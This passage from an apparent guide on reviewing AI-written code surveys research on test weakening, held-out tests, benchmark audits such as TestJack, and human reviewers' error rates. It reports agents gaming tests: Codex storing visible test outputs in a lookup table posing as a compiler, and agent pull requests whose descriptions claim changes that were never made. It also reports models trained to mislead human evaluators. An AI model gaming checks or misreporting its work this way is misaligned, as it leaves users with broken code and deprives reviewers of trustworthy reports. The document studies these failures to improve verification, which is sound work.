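The kind of fault used to check a test matters too. *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), includes 90 tasks in which agents write tests. It replaces the relevant code with a stub and requires the agent's tests to fail. This is the fault in the first row of the table, and even an assertion as weak as `> 0` catches it. The benchmark therefore also has a model compare the tests with a list of cases they must cover. Every model scored roughly 10 to 15 percentage points lower on that list than on the stub check.

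Mutation testing belongs at the end because it treats the current code as correct. If a test expects the 1.2345 that the original, faulty `parse_amount` returns, any inserted fault that changes that result makes the test fail, so the test gets a perfect score even though the value it expects is wrong. Coverage has a similar weakness. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage measured on buggy code is not a good guide to whether the tests will find the bug.

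### How often agents alter or remove tests

Milanese and colleagues provide the largest comparison with human developers. They collected 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They found traces of a coding agent, such as a branch name or a co-author line, in 18,375 of them. They then compared pull requests of similar size within the same project.

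Agents deleted tests less often than people did. Compared with people, agents deleted a test in about 1 to 4 fewer of every 100 pull requests, modified an existing test in 5 to 8 fewer, and added a test in 7 to 10 more, depending on what else the pull request changed. Among pull requests that changed only tests, for example, agents deleted a test in 4.6% and people in 8.1%. When agents modified a test, they removed or rewrote an assertion about as often as people did (14.0% against 13.9%) and added an assertion more often (23.5% against 19.6%).

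This is reassuring about deletion but not about weakening, because changing `== 1234.50` to `> 0` counts as one assertion removed and one added, just like a change that makes the test stricter. The study's most direct measure of weakening is the number of modified tests that lost all their explicit checks. This happened to 458 of the tests that agents modified (0.79%) and 1,658 of those that humans modified (0.49%). Milanese and colleagues say their data don't settle whether agents weaken tests more often, because a few pull requests account for many of the losses and the statistical estimate for a typical project is lower for agents than for humans. Some of the tests may also have had their checks moved into a helper function.

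The sample also contains only merged changes, so it leaves out cases where an agent deleted a test and the reviewer rejected the pull request. The human group probably includes some agent-written changes that show no trace of the agent's involvement.

### Whether agents mock more

Hora and Robbes studied more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects. Of the agent commits that touched tests, 36% added a mock, compared with 26% of the non-agent ones. Some of this gap comes from which projects use agents, because it narrows when the comparison is made within each project. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical shares were 27% for agents and 24% for non-agents, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the shares were 36% and 28%, a small effect.

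Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in Java. In a typical project, 0.80% of the tests that agents added created a mock, compared with 0.94% of those that people added, but the estimates are uncertain enough that either rate could be moderately higher than the other. Both percentages are much lower than Hora and Robbes's, partly because Milanese and colleagues counted individual tests, and only mocks created inside the test itself. Hora and Robbes counted whole commits, and any new name containing a word like "mock", "stub" or "fake".

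Agents probably mock somewhat more in projects that use them heavily, at least outside Java. Neither study shows how many of the mocks replaced the part under test, so a reviewer can't treat a mock as suspicious just because an agent wrote it.

### Tests that require the fault

Since agents mostly add tests, a reviewer will more often face a new test that was wrong from the start than an old one that an agent has weakened. Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and kept the mutants that the project's own tests had missed but that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. The researchers ran every test on both versions, which gives four possible outcomes. The examples here apply them to `parse_amount`:

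| | Passes on correct code | Fails on correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty code | Fault-revealing: `== 1234.50` | Invalid: `== "1234.50"`, which compares a number with text |
| Passes on faulty code | Weak: `> 0` | Fault-enforcing: `== 1.2345` |

Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests, depending on the project, were fault-enforcing, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The rest were weak or invalid. In one SciPy case, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call caused an error. The model wrote a test requiring that error.

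Tools that generate tests generally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, which makes the ratio worse. In this experiment, the model had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed. The few fault-revealing tests were ones that still failed at the end, so an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

Tests that enforce a fault also tend to persist. When Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and their tests forward through each project's later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end. The developers' own tests eventually caught 36.3% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

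The faults were small artificial changes, and the model was given only the old code, the faulty code and the diff. A stronger model with a clear description of the task would probably do better. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) had already described the same tendency in a model that rejected an assertion because the method was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code it was supposed to be checking.

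### When one model writes both

A test, like a justifying comment, is weak evidence if it comes from the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose a model writes a `parse_amount` for German amounts that treats a dot as a thousands separator only when the amount also has a comma. The function turns "1.234" into 1.234 instead of 1234. The model then writes a test that expects 1.234, and the test passes. The model also has its own code in front of it when it writes the test, and that code influences the test.

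In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tried to measure that influence. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to short Python tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers kept solutions with hard-to-find faults and had the models write tests either before any code existed or after the faulty code. Tests written first detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written afterwards. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't appear to help.

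These rates show how little a pass can be worth. Let $p$ be the share of a model's functions that are faulty and $d$ the share of faulty functions that its tests detect. If sound code always passes, the chance that a function is faulty despite passing is

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 20%, passing tests written after the code lower the chance of a fault only to 17.7%, and passing tests written first lower it to 15.8%. Tests that detected 80% of faults would lower it to 4.8%. Konstantinou and colleagues left out the easy faults, so a pass lowers the chance further than this in ordinary work, but the calculation shows why even a long list of passing tests from the same model is weak evidence that the code is correct.

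Having a model write the expected results from the requirement, without seeing the code, removes one source of the shared error. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models did this for ten real Java bugs, and their answers agreed more with the requirement than with the program. The sample was small, and the researchers had derived each requirement from the eventual fix, so it already described the right behaviour. A larger problem is that models often get the expected result wrong anyway. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even with an explicit specification and inputs chosen to trigger the fault. For the invoicing program, it would be safer to take a few amounts from real German invoices and have a person write down what each one means.

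### When the requirement has changed

Sometimes the old test is wrong and the agent is right to change it. Suppose the accountants decide to round tax on every line after all, because customers like to add up the lines themselves. The expected tax on the three small items is now 0.57 instead of 0.56. An agent that copied the program's faulty output would have produced the same diff. Only a record from outside the program can distinguish the two, for example in the commit message:

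```
Change expected tax in test_small_items from 0.56 to 0.57

Decision: round tax on each line, not once per invoice
(issue 212, approved by accounting on 3 March).
By hand: 0.99 x 19% = 0.1881, rounded to 0.19; three lines make 0.57.
```

The message states the decision, who made it, and how to derive the new number without running the program. The reviewer should still open issue 212, because an agent could have written the message too. Putting the test change in its own commit also saves reviewers from having to find it in a large diff.

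The record for a skipped test should give the reason and the condition for bringing the test back. If the reason is a known defect, pytest can mark the test as an expected failure instead. The test then keeps running, and if the mark is strict, the suite fails once the test passes, so somebody will remove the mark. For a mock, the record should name another test that runs the real code the mock replaces.

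Many new requirements call for adding a test and keeping the old one. When Germany lowered its standard VAT rate from 19% to 16% for the second half of 2020, the total on a 100-euro invoice fell from 119 euros to 116. Invoices for June still needed the old rate, so the program had to pass both tests, each with its own date. Changing 119 to 116 in the existing test would have looked reasonable, but it would have removed the check on the old rate.

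An agent may also fail to update a test that should change. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex and a third agent could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. In the invoicing program, a test called `test_tax_rounds_once_per_invoice` would pass under both rounding rules if its invoice had only one line. No failure would prompt an agent to update it, and the next developer to read it would learn the wrong rule.

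## Checks that run the code

A reviewer who suspects the multiplication by 1000 is wrong can find out by running the code on "12,50". In most software, the right answer is harder to know than it is for a German invoice, so the reviewer needs a trustworthy source for that answer as well as an input that exposes the defect. Programming benchmarks provide a *reference solution*, which their makers accept as correct. TestJack, the auditing system from the earlier sections, depends on this reference solution.

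### TestJack step by step

TestJack's auditor is a coding agent running GPT-5.5. It re-examines a solution that has passed by using three copies of the program: one with the audited solution, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Suppose the audited solution is the multiplication by 1000 and the reference solution is the table of separators.

The auditor first splits the task description into requirements small enough to test, typically 15 to 60, and notes which ones the official tests cover. For example, "Read amounts in the customer's own format" would become separate entries for American amounts, German amounts with one thousands dot, German amounts without a dot, and German amounts above a million. The single official test, "1.234,50", covers only the second.

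Next, the auditor measures which parts of the new code the official tests never execute. This would not expose the multiplication, because the official test runs that line and passes. The test skips only the American path, which works. Here the auditor arrives at "12,50" from the list of requirements.

The measurement was more useful on a task for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record each album's image files, which required a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution collected the filenames but never created the column. It passed because the benchmark's only graded test checks that the program collects the filenames. The official tests executed only 6.7% of the lines the solution added. Navidrome's own older tests fail on this solution with the message "no such column", but the benchmark doesn't run them.

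The auditor also looks for the signs described earlier, such as literals copied from the tests. It then writes a test for each suspected violation:

```python
def test_small_german_amount():
    assert invoice_amount("12,50", "de_DE") == 12.50
```

The test is kept only if the reference solution passes it and the audited solution fails it. Finally, a second model reads the task description and decides whether the task requires what the test checks. Its instructions forbid inferring requirements from the reference solution.

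Yao and colleagues state the condition for a valid test $t$ as

$$t \text{ checks some } q \in \mathcal{Q}(P) \;\land\; t(R[G]) = \text{pass} \;\land\; t(R[s]) = \text{fail}.$$

The test must check a requirement in $\mathcal{Q}(P)$, the set of requirements in the task description $P$. It must pass on $R[G]$, the program with the reference solution, and fail on $R[s]$, the program with the audited solution.

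Running the reference solution catches tests with a wrong expected value. If the auditor believed that the German "1.234" means 1.234, its test would fail on the separator table, which returns 1234, and the auditor would have to correct or drop the test. *DevIntent* (2026) ran known solutions to 49 short programming problems against newly written tests and found faulty tests for two of the problems. One of those tests expected the wrong median.

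The requirement has to come from the task because a reference solution also contains choices that nobody asked for. The separator table raises a `KeyError` for a French customer. Another programmer might raise a clearer error of a different type, and a test that required `KeyError` would reject good code. An earlier tool only compared solutions with a reference. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers could confirm that 28.6% of the solutions that differed were wrong, but they could not judge most of the others either way.

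When a requirement is only implied, TestJack counts how many of the benchmarked models usually omit the behaviour. If more than half do, it attributes the omission to the task description and lets the solutions pass. This rule is reasonable but lenient, because several models may neglect the same clear requirement, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the audit found

The audit covered solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resolution rate in the table is the share of all attempts that count as solved.

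| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Violated a requirement | Resolution rate before | Resolution rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

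DeepSWE supplied four in five of the violations. Without it, the rate would be 305 out of 1,639, or 18.6%. Its high rate is surprising because its tests were written from scratch to avoid the weak tests of older benchmarks. Its tasks are long, which may give a solution more requirements to miss.

The 34.4% includes both the gzip file cut to length, which the agent plainly wrote to satisfy a test, and the missing database column, which looks like an oversight, so it is not a rate of workarounds. The auditor is instructed to give deliberate gaming a different verdict from a solution that covers only the tested part of the task, and to choose the milder verdict when the evidence is ambiguous. But Yao and colleagues don't report how many solutions received each verdict, so the share of workarounds among the 1,545 could be small or large.

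They also don't report having human programmers systematically check the verdicts. Each verdict does come with a test that anyone can rerun, which is much better than a model's opinion alone. The test proves that the two solutions behave differently, but a model still judges whether the task required the reference solution's behaviour.

The corrected resolution rate also leaves out good solutions that benchmarks wrongly reject. TestJack re-examines only solutions that passed, so its audit can lower the rate but never raise it. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions. A solution that does everything the task asks still fails if it has no function of that name.

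*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of one of the five benchmarks, flagged 200 tasks. The faults included both tests that demand unstated behaviour and tests that miss part of the change. *CodeAssay* (2026), another coding benchmark, repaired its tests, task descriptions and reference solutions. After the repairs, 83 of 1,890 programs newly failed and 87 newly passed, so the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. An audit that also looked at failed attempts would probably have lowered the resolution rate by less than TestJack did.

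### Sharing tests between solutions

Auditing every solution separately takes a lot of work, and solutions to the same task often fail for the same reason. One variant of TestJack therefore saves work by writing some tests from the task description before looking at any solution, auditing a few solutions chosen at random, and running every valid test on all the others.

One task was to add a cookie store to httpx, a Python library for web requests. Of the 42 solutions that had passed the official tests, 11 failed the tests written in advance. Three audits then led to four more tests, which another 13 solutions failed. One of the audited solutions lost a cookie's "secure" mark when it copied the cookie from an older kind of store, so the program would have sent the cookie over an unencrypted connection. The official tests checked copying and secure cookies separately, but never copied a secure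 cookie.

On the three benchmarks with enough solutions per task, the cheaper variant found 72.4% of the violations that the full audit had found, at 15.4% of the cost. It also rejected 1,863 solutions, compared with the full audit's 1,265, and only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear task descriptions. In one task, a scrolling text display needed a flag showing whether it was following the newest line. The description didn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off, and all 30 audited solutions used a different value from the reference solution. A test based on the reference solution's value would reject all 30, so rejections from the cheaper variant need to be checked.

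### Tests the agent never sees

Held-out tests are simpler, because somebody writes them before the agent starts and no one has to audit each solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used them on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a full specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, for example, the visible tests separately check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The reference version of each program passes both sets.

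The measure is the difference between the two pass rates,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

In the most extreme case that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognises a test program, looks up the stored output and produces code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

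An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software controlling the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the table instead of a compiler that partly worked. A team runs the same risk if it lets an agent make many attempts and automatically keeps the one that passes the most tests.

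Large gaps were more common than deliberate exploits like this, which were rare. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the controlling software chose between versions. Gaps also grew with task size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The models tested are no longer current, and weaker models had larger gaps, so newer ones may do better.

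Most of the gap came from features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap", but say this failure wasn't deliberate. An agent can try to build the whole database and still miss how its parts interact. A failed held-out test therefore shows that the code has a defect, but not how the defect arose.

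A small gap doesn't prove quality either. A compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero, and the genuine compiler had a gap of only 10 points although it failed more than half the held-out tests. Judging quality requires the held-out pass rate as well as the gap.

Showing the agent more demanding tests helped in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and changed little on several others. Better tests seem to help when the agent could have done the work but had no reason to, and to help less when the work is too hard for it.

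### Shared blind spots

Held-out tests catch a workaround only if they differ from the visible tests in a way that makes it fail. A held-out test using "12,50" would expose the multiplication by 1000, but one using "2.345,60" would not. In *EvilGenie*, the benchmark that makes it easy to hard-code answers, held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap in a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from 61 held-out tests containing invalid programs. The compiler should have rejected these programs but accepted many of them, including one that passes three arguments to a function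 that takes two. The collection used in development contains only valid programs, so it never required the compiler to report an error.

Without those 61 tests, the gap would have almost disappeared and the compiler would have looked nearly perfect. Half of the 299 held-out tests came from the same collection that the developers had used, so they weren't really held out for this compiler. A team that keeps tests back should make sure that the agent hasn't seen them elsewhere, and should include inputs that the program must reject. A failing test also stops being held out once somebody pastes it into the agent's prompt. The agent can then write a special case for it, so the team needs a new test.

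### Projects without a reference solution

In everyday work, developers have no correct version to compare the agent's code with, because producing one is the agent's job. TestJack's instructions allow other sources for the right answer, such as an explicit sentence in the task or a small independent implementation, but all the results above used a reference solution. Most projects have three substitutes for one.

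**The previous version** shows what the program did before the change. Suppose the agent has repaired `parse_amount` on the assumption that all customers are European, as in the section on comments. American amounts were right before, so they should stay the same:

```python
for text in ["0.99", "12.50", "1,234.50"]:
    assert new.parse_amount(text, "en_US") == old.parse_amount(text, "en_US")
```

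The last amount exposes the defect, because the old function returns 1234.50 and the new one returns 1.2345. The comparison is of little use for German amounts, because the old result was wrong and both the correct repair and the multiplication differ from it. The old program read "12,50" as 1250, the correct repair reads it as 12.50, and the multiplication turns it into 1,250,000.

When the old and new versions of a program behave differently, somebody who knows what the change was supposed to do has to judge whether the difference is intentional. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how often it is. The system in the paper selects risky changes to Meta's software and generates tests that pass on the old version but fail on the new one. It produced at least one such test for 7.9% of changes when a model guessed the purpose of a change,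 listed ways it could go wrong, and wrote tests for those mistakes. When the model looked for any difference, the figure was 4.0%.

After filtering out likely false alarms, the researchers asked engineers about 41 of the differences. The engineers confirmed 8 as bugs (19.5%), and 4 of those would have caused serious failures. Dismissing an intended change took only a few minutes, so the method seems worthwhile even if only one difference in five is a real bug. But it can't find a defect that both versions share, or check a new feature, which has no earlier behaviour to compare with.

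**A property that must always hold** can replace individual expected results. If the program writes an amount in a customer's format and reads it back, it should get the same amount. Hypothesis, a Python library, can test this on many generated amounts:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

MARKS = {"en_US": (",", "."), "de_DE": (".", ",")}

def write_amount(cents, locale):
    thousands, decimal = MARKS[locale]
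    whole = f"{cents // 100:,}".replace(",", thousands)
    return f"{whole}{decimal}{cents % 100:02d}"

@given(st.integers(0, 10**9), st.sampled_from(["en_US", "de_DE"]))
def test_round_trip(cents, locale):
    text = write_amount(cents, locale)
    assert invoice_amount(text, locale) == cents / 100
```

When a generated amount fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also fails. For the multiplication by 1000, the simplest is one cent, "0,01", which becomes a bill for 1,000 euros.

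Models can propose such properties too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Code, that looks for properties with strong support in a Python project, writes Hypothesis tests for them and reconsiders each failure before reporting a bug. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) applied this approach with Claude Opus 5 to software including databases and compilers. Of 180 reports, the projects' developers had confirmed 65 as new bugs and rejected 3. Another 44 were duplicates of earlier reports, and most of the rest were still undecided. An agent had already discarded likely false alarms, so the low rejection rate doesn't show how often the tests were right before this filtering.

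The project's documentation contained 78% of the properties. In software for running language models, 38% came from the code itself. This is riskier because, as with the tests in the last section, a property taken from faulty code may hold only when the fault is present.

A property can also be true of code that does nothing. If `compress` and `decompress` are both stubs that return their input unchanged, compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original. The reviewer would need a second property, for instance that a long, repetitive file gets smaller when compressed.

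Testing with **randomly generated inputs** requires even less knowledge of the right answer if the reviewer only watches for crashes. But watching for crashes is also the weakest substitute for that knowledge, because most of the wrong invoices in this example didn't cause one. An agent can even do better on this check by swallowing errors. The version of `parse_amount` that returns 0.0 whenever something goes wrong won't crash, no matter how many random inputs it receives.

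Random inputs can also miss rare cases. If a share $p$ of the generated inputs triggers a defect, $n$ independent inputs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose a patch handles every German amount correctly except those under 1,000 euros, and a test compares 1,000 results with the right answers, using amounts drawn evenly from zero to ten million. Only one amount in 10,000 is small enough, so the test misses the defect with probability

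$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 90\%.$$

Choosing the number of digits first, and then the digits, would make small amounts common and expose the defect almost immediately.

The substitutes catch different patches. This table assumes that the generated amounts go up to ten million and always have two decimals:

| Faulty patch | Same American results as before | Writing and reading back | Crashes on random amounts |
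|---|---|---|---|
| Branch for "1.234,50" | misses it | catches it | catches it |
| Multiplication by 1000 | misses it | catches it | catches it |
| European format for everybody | catches it | catches it | catches it |
| Every error becomes 0.0 | misses it | catches it | misses it |
| German dot counts as a thousands separator only if there is also a comma | misses it | misses it | misses it |

All three checks miss the patch in the last row, which misreads "1.234", because `write_amount` always adds the cents, so every generated German amount has a comma. A reviewer could add amounts without cents to the generator in a minute, but would first have to know that customers type them.

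## How reliably human reviewers notice

A human reviewer who has processed German invoices knows that customers type "1.234" and leave out the cents, and so could catch the patch that all three automatic checks missed. Most of the published evidence can't show how often reviewers do, because it comes from surveys of what developers believe they do or from review records, which include only what somebody chose to write down. To measure how many defects reviewers find, researchers need an experiment in which they already know which code is defective.

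### What developers say

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, of whom 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. Manual review was the most common method, named by 78.1%, while 46.0% said they run automated tests. Jahan and colleagues warn that the answers describe reported practice, not how well it works. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 3.6% said they rarely or never verify the code, but 10.2% chose "rarely validate" in a later question about their methods.

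Of the respondents, 49.6% had noticed temporary workarounds in AI-generated code, but a survey can't count the workarounds they missed. In follow-up interviews with 20 of them, 14 said they test generated code, but only 4 said they examine edge cases, where most of the faulty invoice patches fail. One interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and still hadn't looked at every file after two weeks of reviewing.

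*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests by people and by AI. Most (61.1%) said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. For those changes, 55.2% accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. The extra strictness they report therefore relies partly on their own judgement, and the survey didn't test how good that judgement is.

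In a 2026 New Relic survey of US technology companies, most teams often shipped AI-generated code without checking it line by line, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. New Relic sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits if customers conclude that review before release isn't enough. It also claims that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as "peer-reviewed human-authored code", but part of that difference may come from the peer review.

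### What review records show

GitHub's review guide claims that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" code written by agents. The claim comes from *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments. The data covered 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise.

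Huang and colleagues also measured how closely the new functions in each pull request resembled the project's existing functions. On a scale where 1 means practically the same function, the closest match averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant and lets duplicated code through.

The study doesn't establish this, because it measured duplication in a single project and emotions across all of them, and it didn't check whether the reviewers who wrote friendly comments had overlooked any duplication. A duplicated function isn't necessarily defective either. The tone of a comment is also a weak indicator of whether the reviewer found a defect. A reviewer who writes "This bills 12,50 as 1,250,000" has caught the defect in a neutral tone, while one who writes "Great work, thanks!" sounds joyful but may have missed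 it. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with a program. The study measured only the tone of comments, so GitHub's statement about how reviewers feel when they approve code goes further than the evidence.

Approvals without comments are even harder to interpret, because a reviewer who spent an hour on the code and found nothing leaves the same record as one who approved it without reading it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review agents' pull requests, counts every pull request without comments as unreviewed, though it acknowledges that someone may have approved it silently.

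*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs that reviewers at one company missed more defects in AI-written code by checking whether developers had to fix it more often after the merge. Developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of a pull request labelled as AI-written. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The two effects differed by only 0.3 points (p = 0.78), so these developers were probably just busier.

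That result is only suggestive, as the study acknowledges, because it couldn't determine whether a fix concerned the same code. The study also stops after two weeks, and a well-hidden defect can easily take longer to appear.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reviewers can sometimes catch a problem by comparing a pull request's description with its diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this automatically for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score is

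$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t,$$

where $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, $s_f$ whether the change touches the types of file that the description mentions, and $s_t$ whether the wording suits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. If an agent claims to have added tests but changed no test file, $s_f$ may fall to zero. The score is then at most 0.6, even if everything else fits.

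By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 74% of the flags were correct and that the score had flagged about 55% of the real mismatches. The researchers also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes that the agent had made.

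Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap does not by itself show that reviewers notice false descriptions, because much of it comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Excluding Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some flagged pull requests were unfinished and could be rejected without anyone detecting a hidden defect. Flagged pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

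The score is of little use for spotting workarounds. If an agent described the multiplication by 1000 as "Fix wrong totals on German invoices", the score would probably be high, because the description and the change are both short and the change is to the right kind of file. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) measures how close descriptions are in meaning to commit messages, and commit messages to the code. It too had no verified labels showing which descriptions were accurate.

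### Experiments with known defects

The clearest error rates come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which ten students experienced in Python judged programs that a small language model had written for 250 programming problems. The students had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. The researchers determined whether each program was correct using a larger set of tests, with an average of 34 per problem.

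The students judged programs from before and after a round of reinforcement learning. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After this training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were correct barely more often. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The share of wrong programs that they approved rose by 18.3 points.

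Some of the trained model's programs were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote. The model was tiny by current standards, and an engineer who knows a codebase may do much better than a student with an unfamiliar problem, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to current agents. The more useful finding is that training a model to pass the checks people usually make can leave those checks much less informative.

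More recent experiments used planted defects but mostly didn't measure how often reviewers noticed them. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code each, three of which had two to four planted bugs apiece. The researchers were studying how labels describing the code's author affect ratings. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but the same code got better ratings when it was attributed to a principal engineer instead of a beginner. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. They counted the comments but didn't report how many identified a bug.

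*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as each reviewed four Python files containing planted faults, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer in more complex code, but their eye movements didn't show more thorough reading. The researchers chose not to score how many faults participants found.

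*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave 917 students AI-generated code, sometimes with an injected bug. The students succeeded in 89.57% of 2,636 sessions. But a session could include several rounds with the AI, so the figure doesn't show how often a student noticed a bug by reading the code. And most of the injected bugs were small, local changes.

Two other experiments tested whether people review code better when they know that AI wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), participants who knew were better at checking and repairing the code. Rahman and colleagues summarise a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the author as a human or an AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

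None of these experiments studied workarounds separately. A workaround might be easier to notice than an ordinary mistake because a branch for German invoices looks odd, or harder because the tests pass and a comment may make the odd code seem justified. The closest evidence, from Wen and colleagues, suggests only that people with limited time can approve many wrong programs, even when they can run them.

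### What maintainers reject

Experienced maintainers represent everyday reviewers better than students do. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

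The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had in fact merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores

$$0.34 / 0.68 = 50\%.$$

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

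The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The reasons varied between models. Maintainers reported functional problems more often with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with its predecessor, while the later improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. METR also asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, but doesn't include the times in its results.

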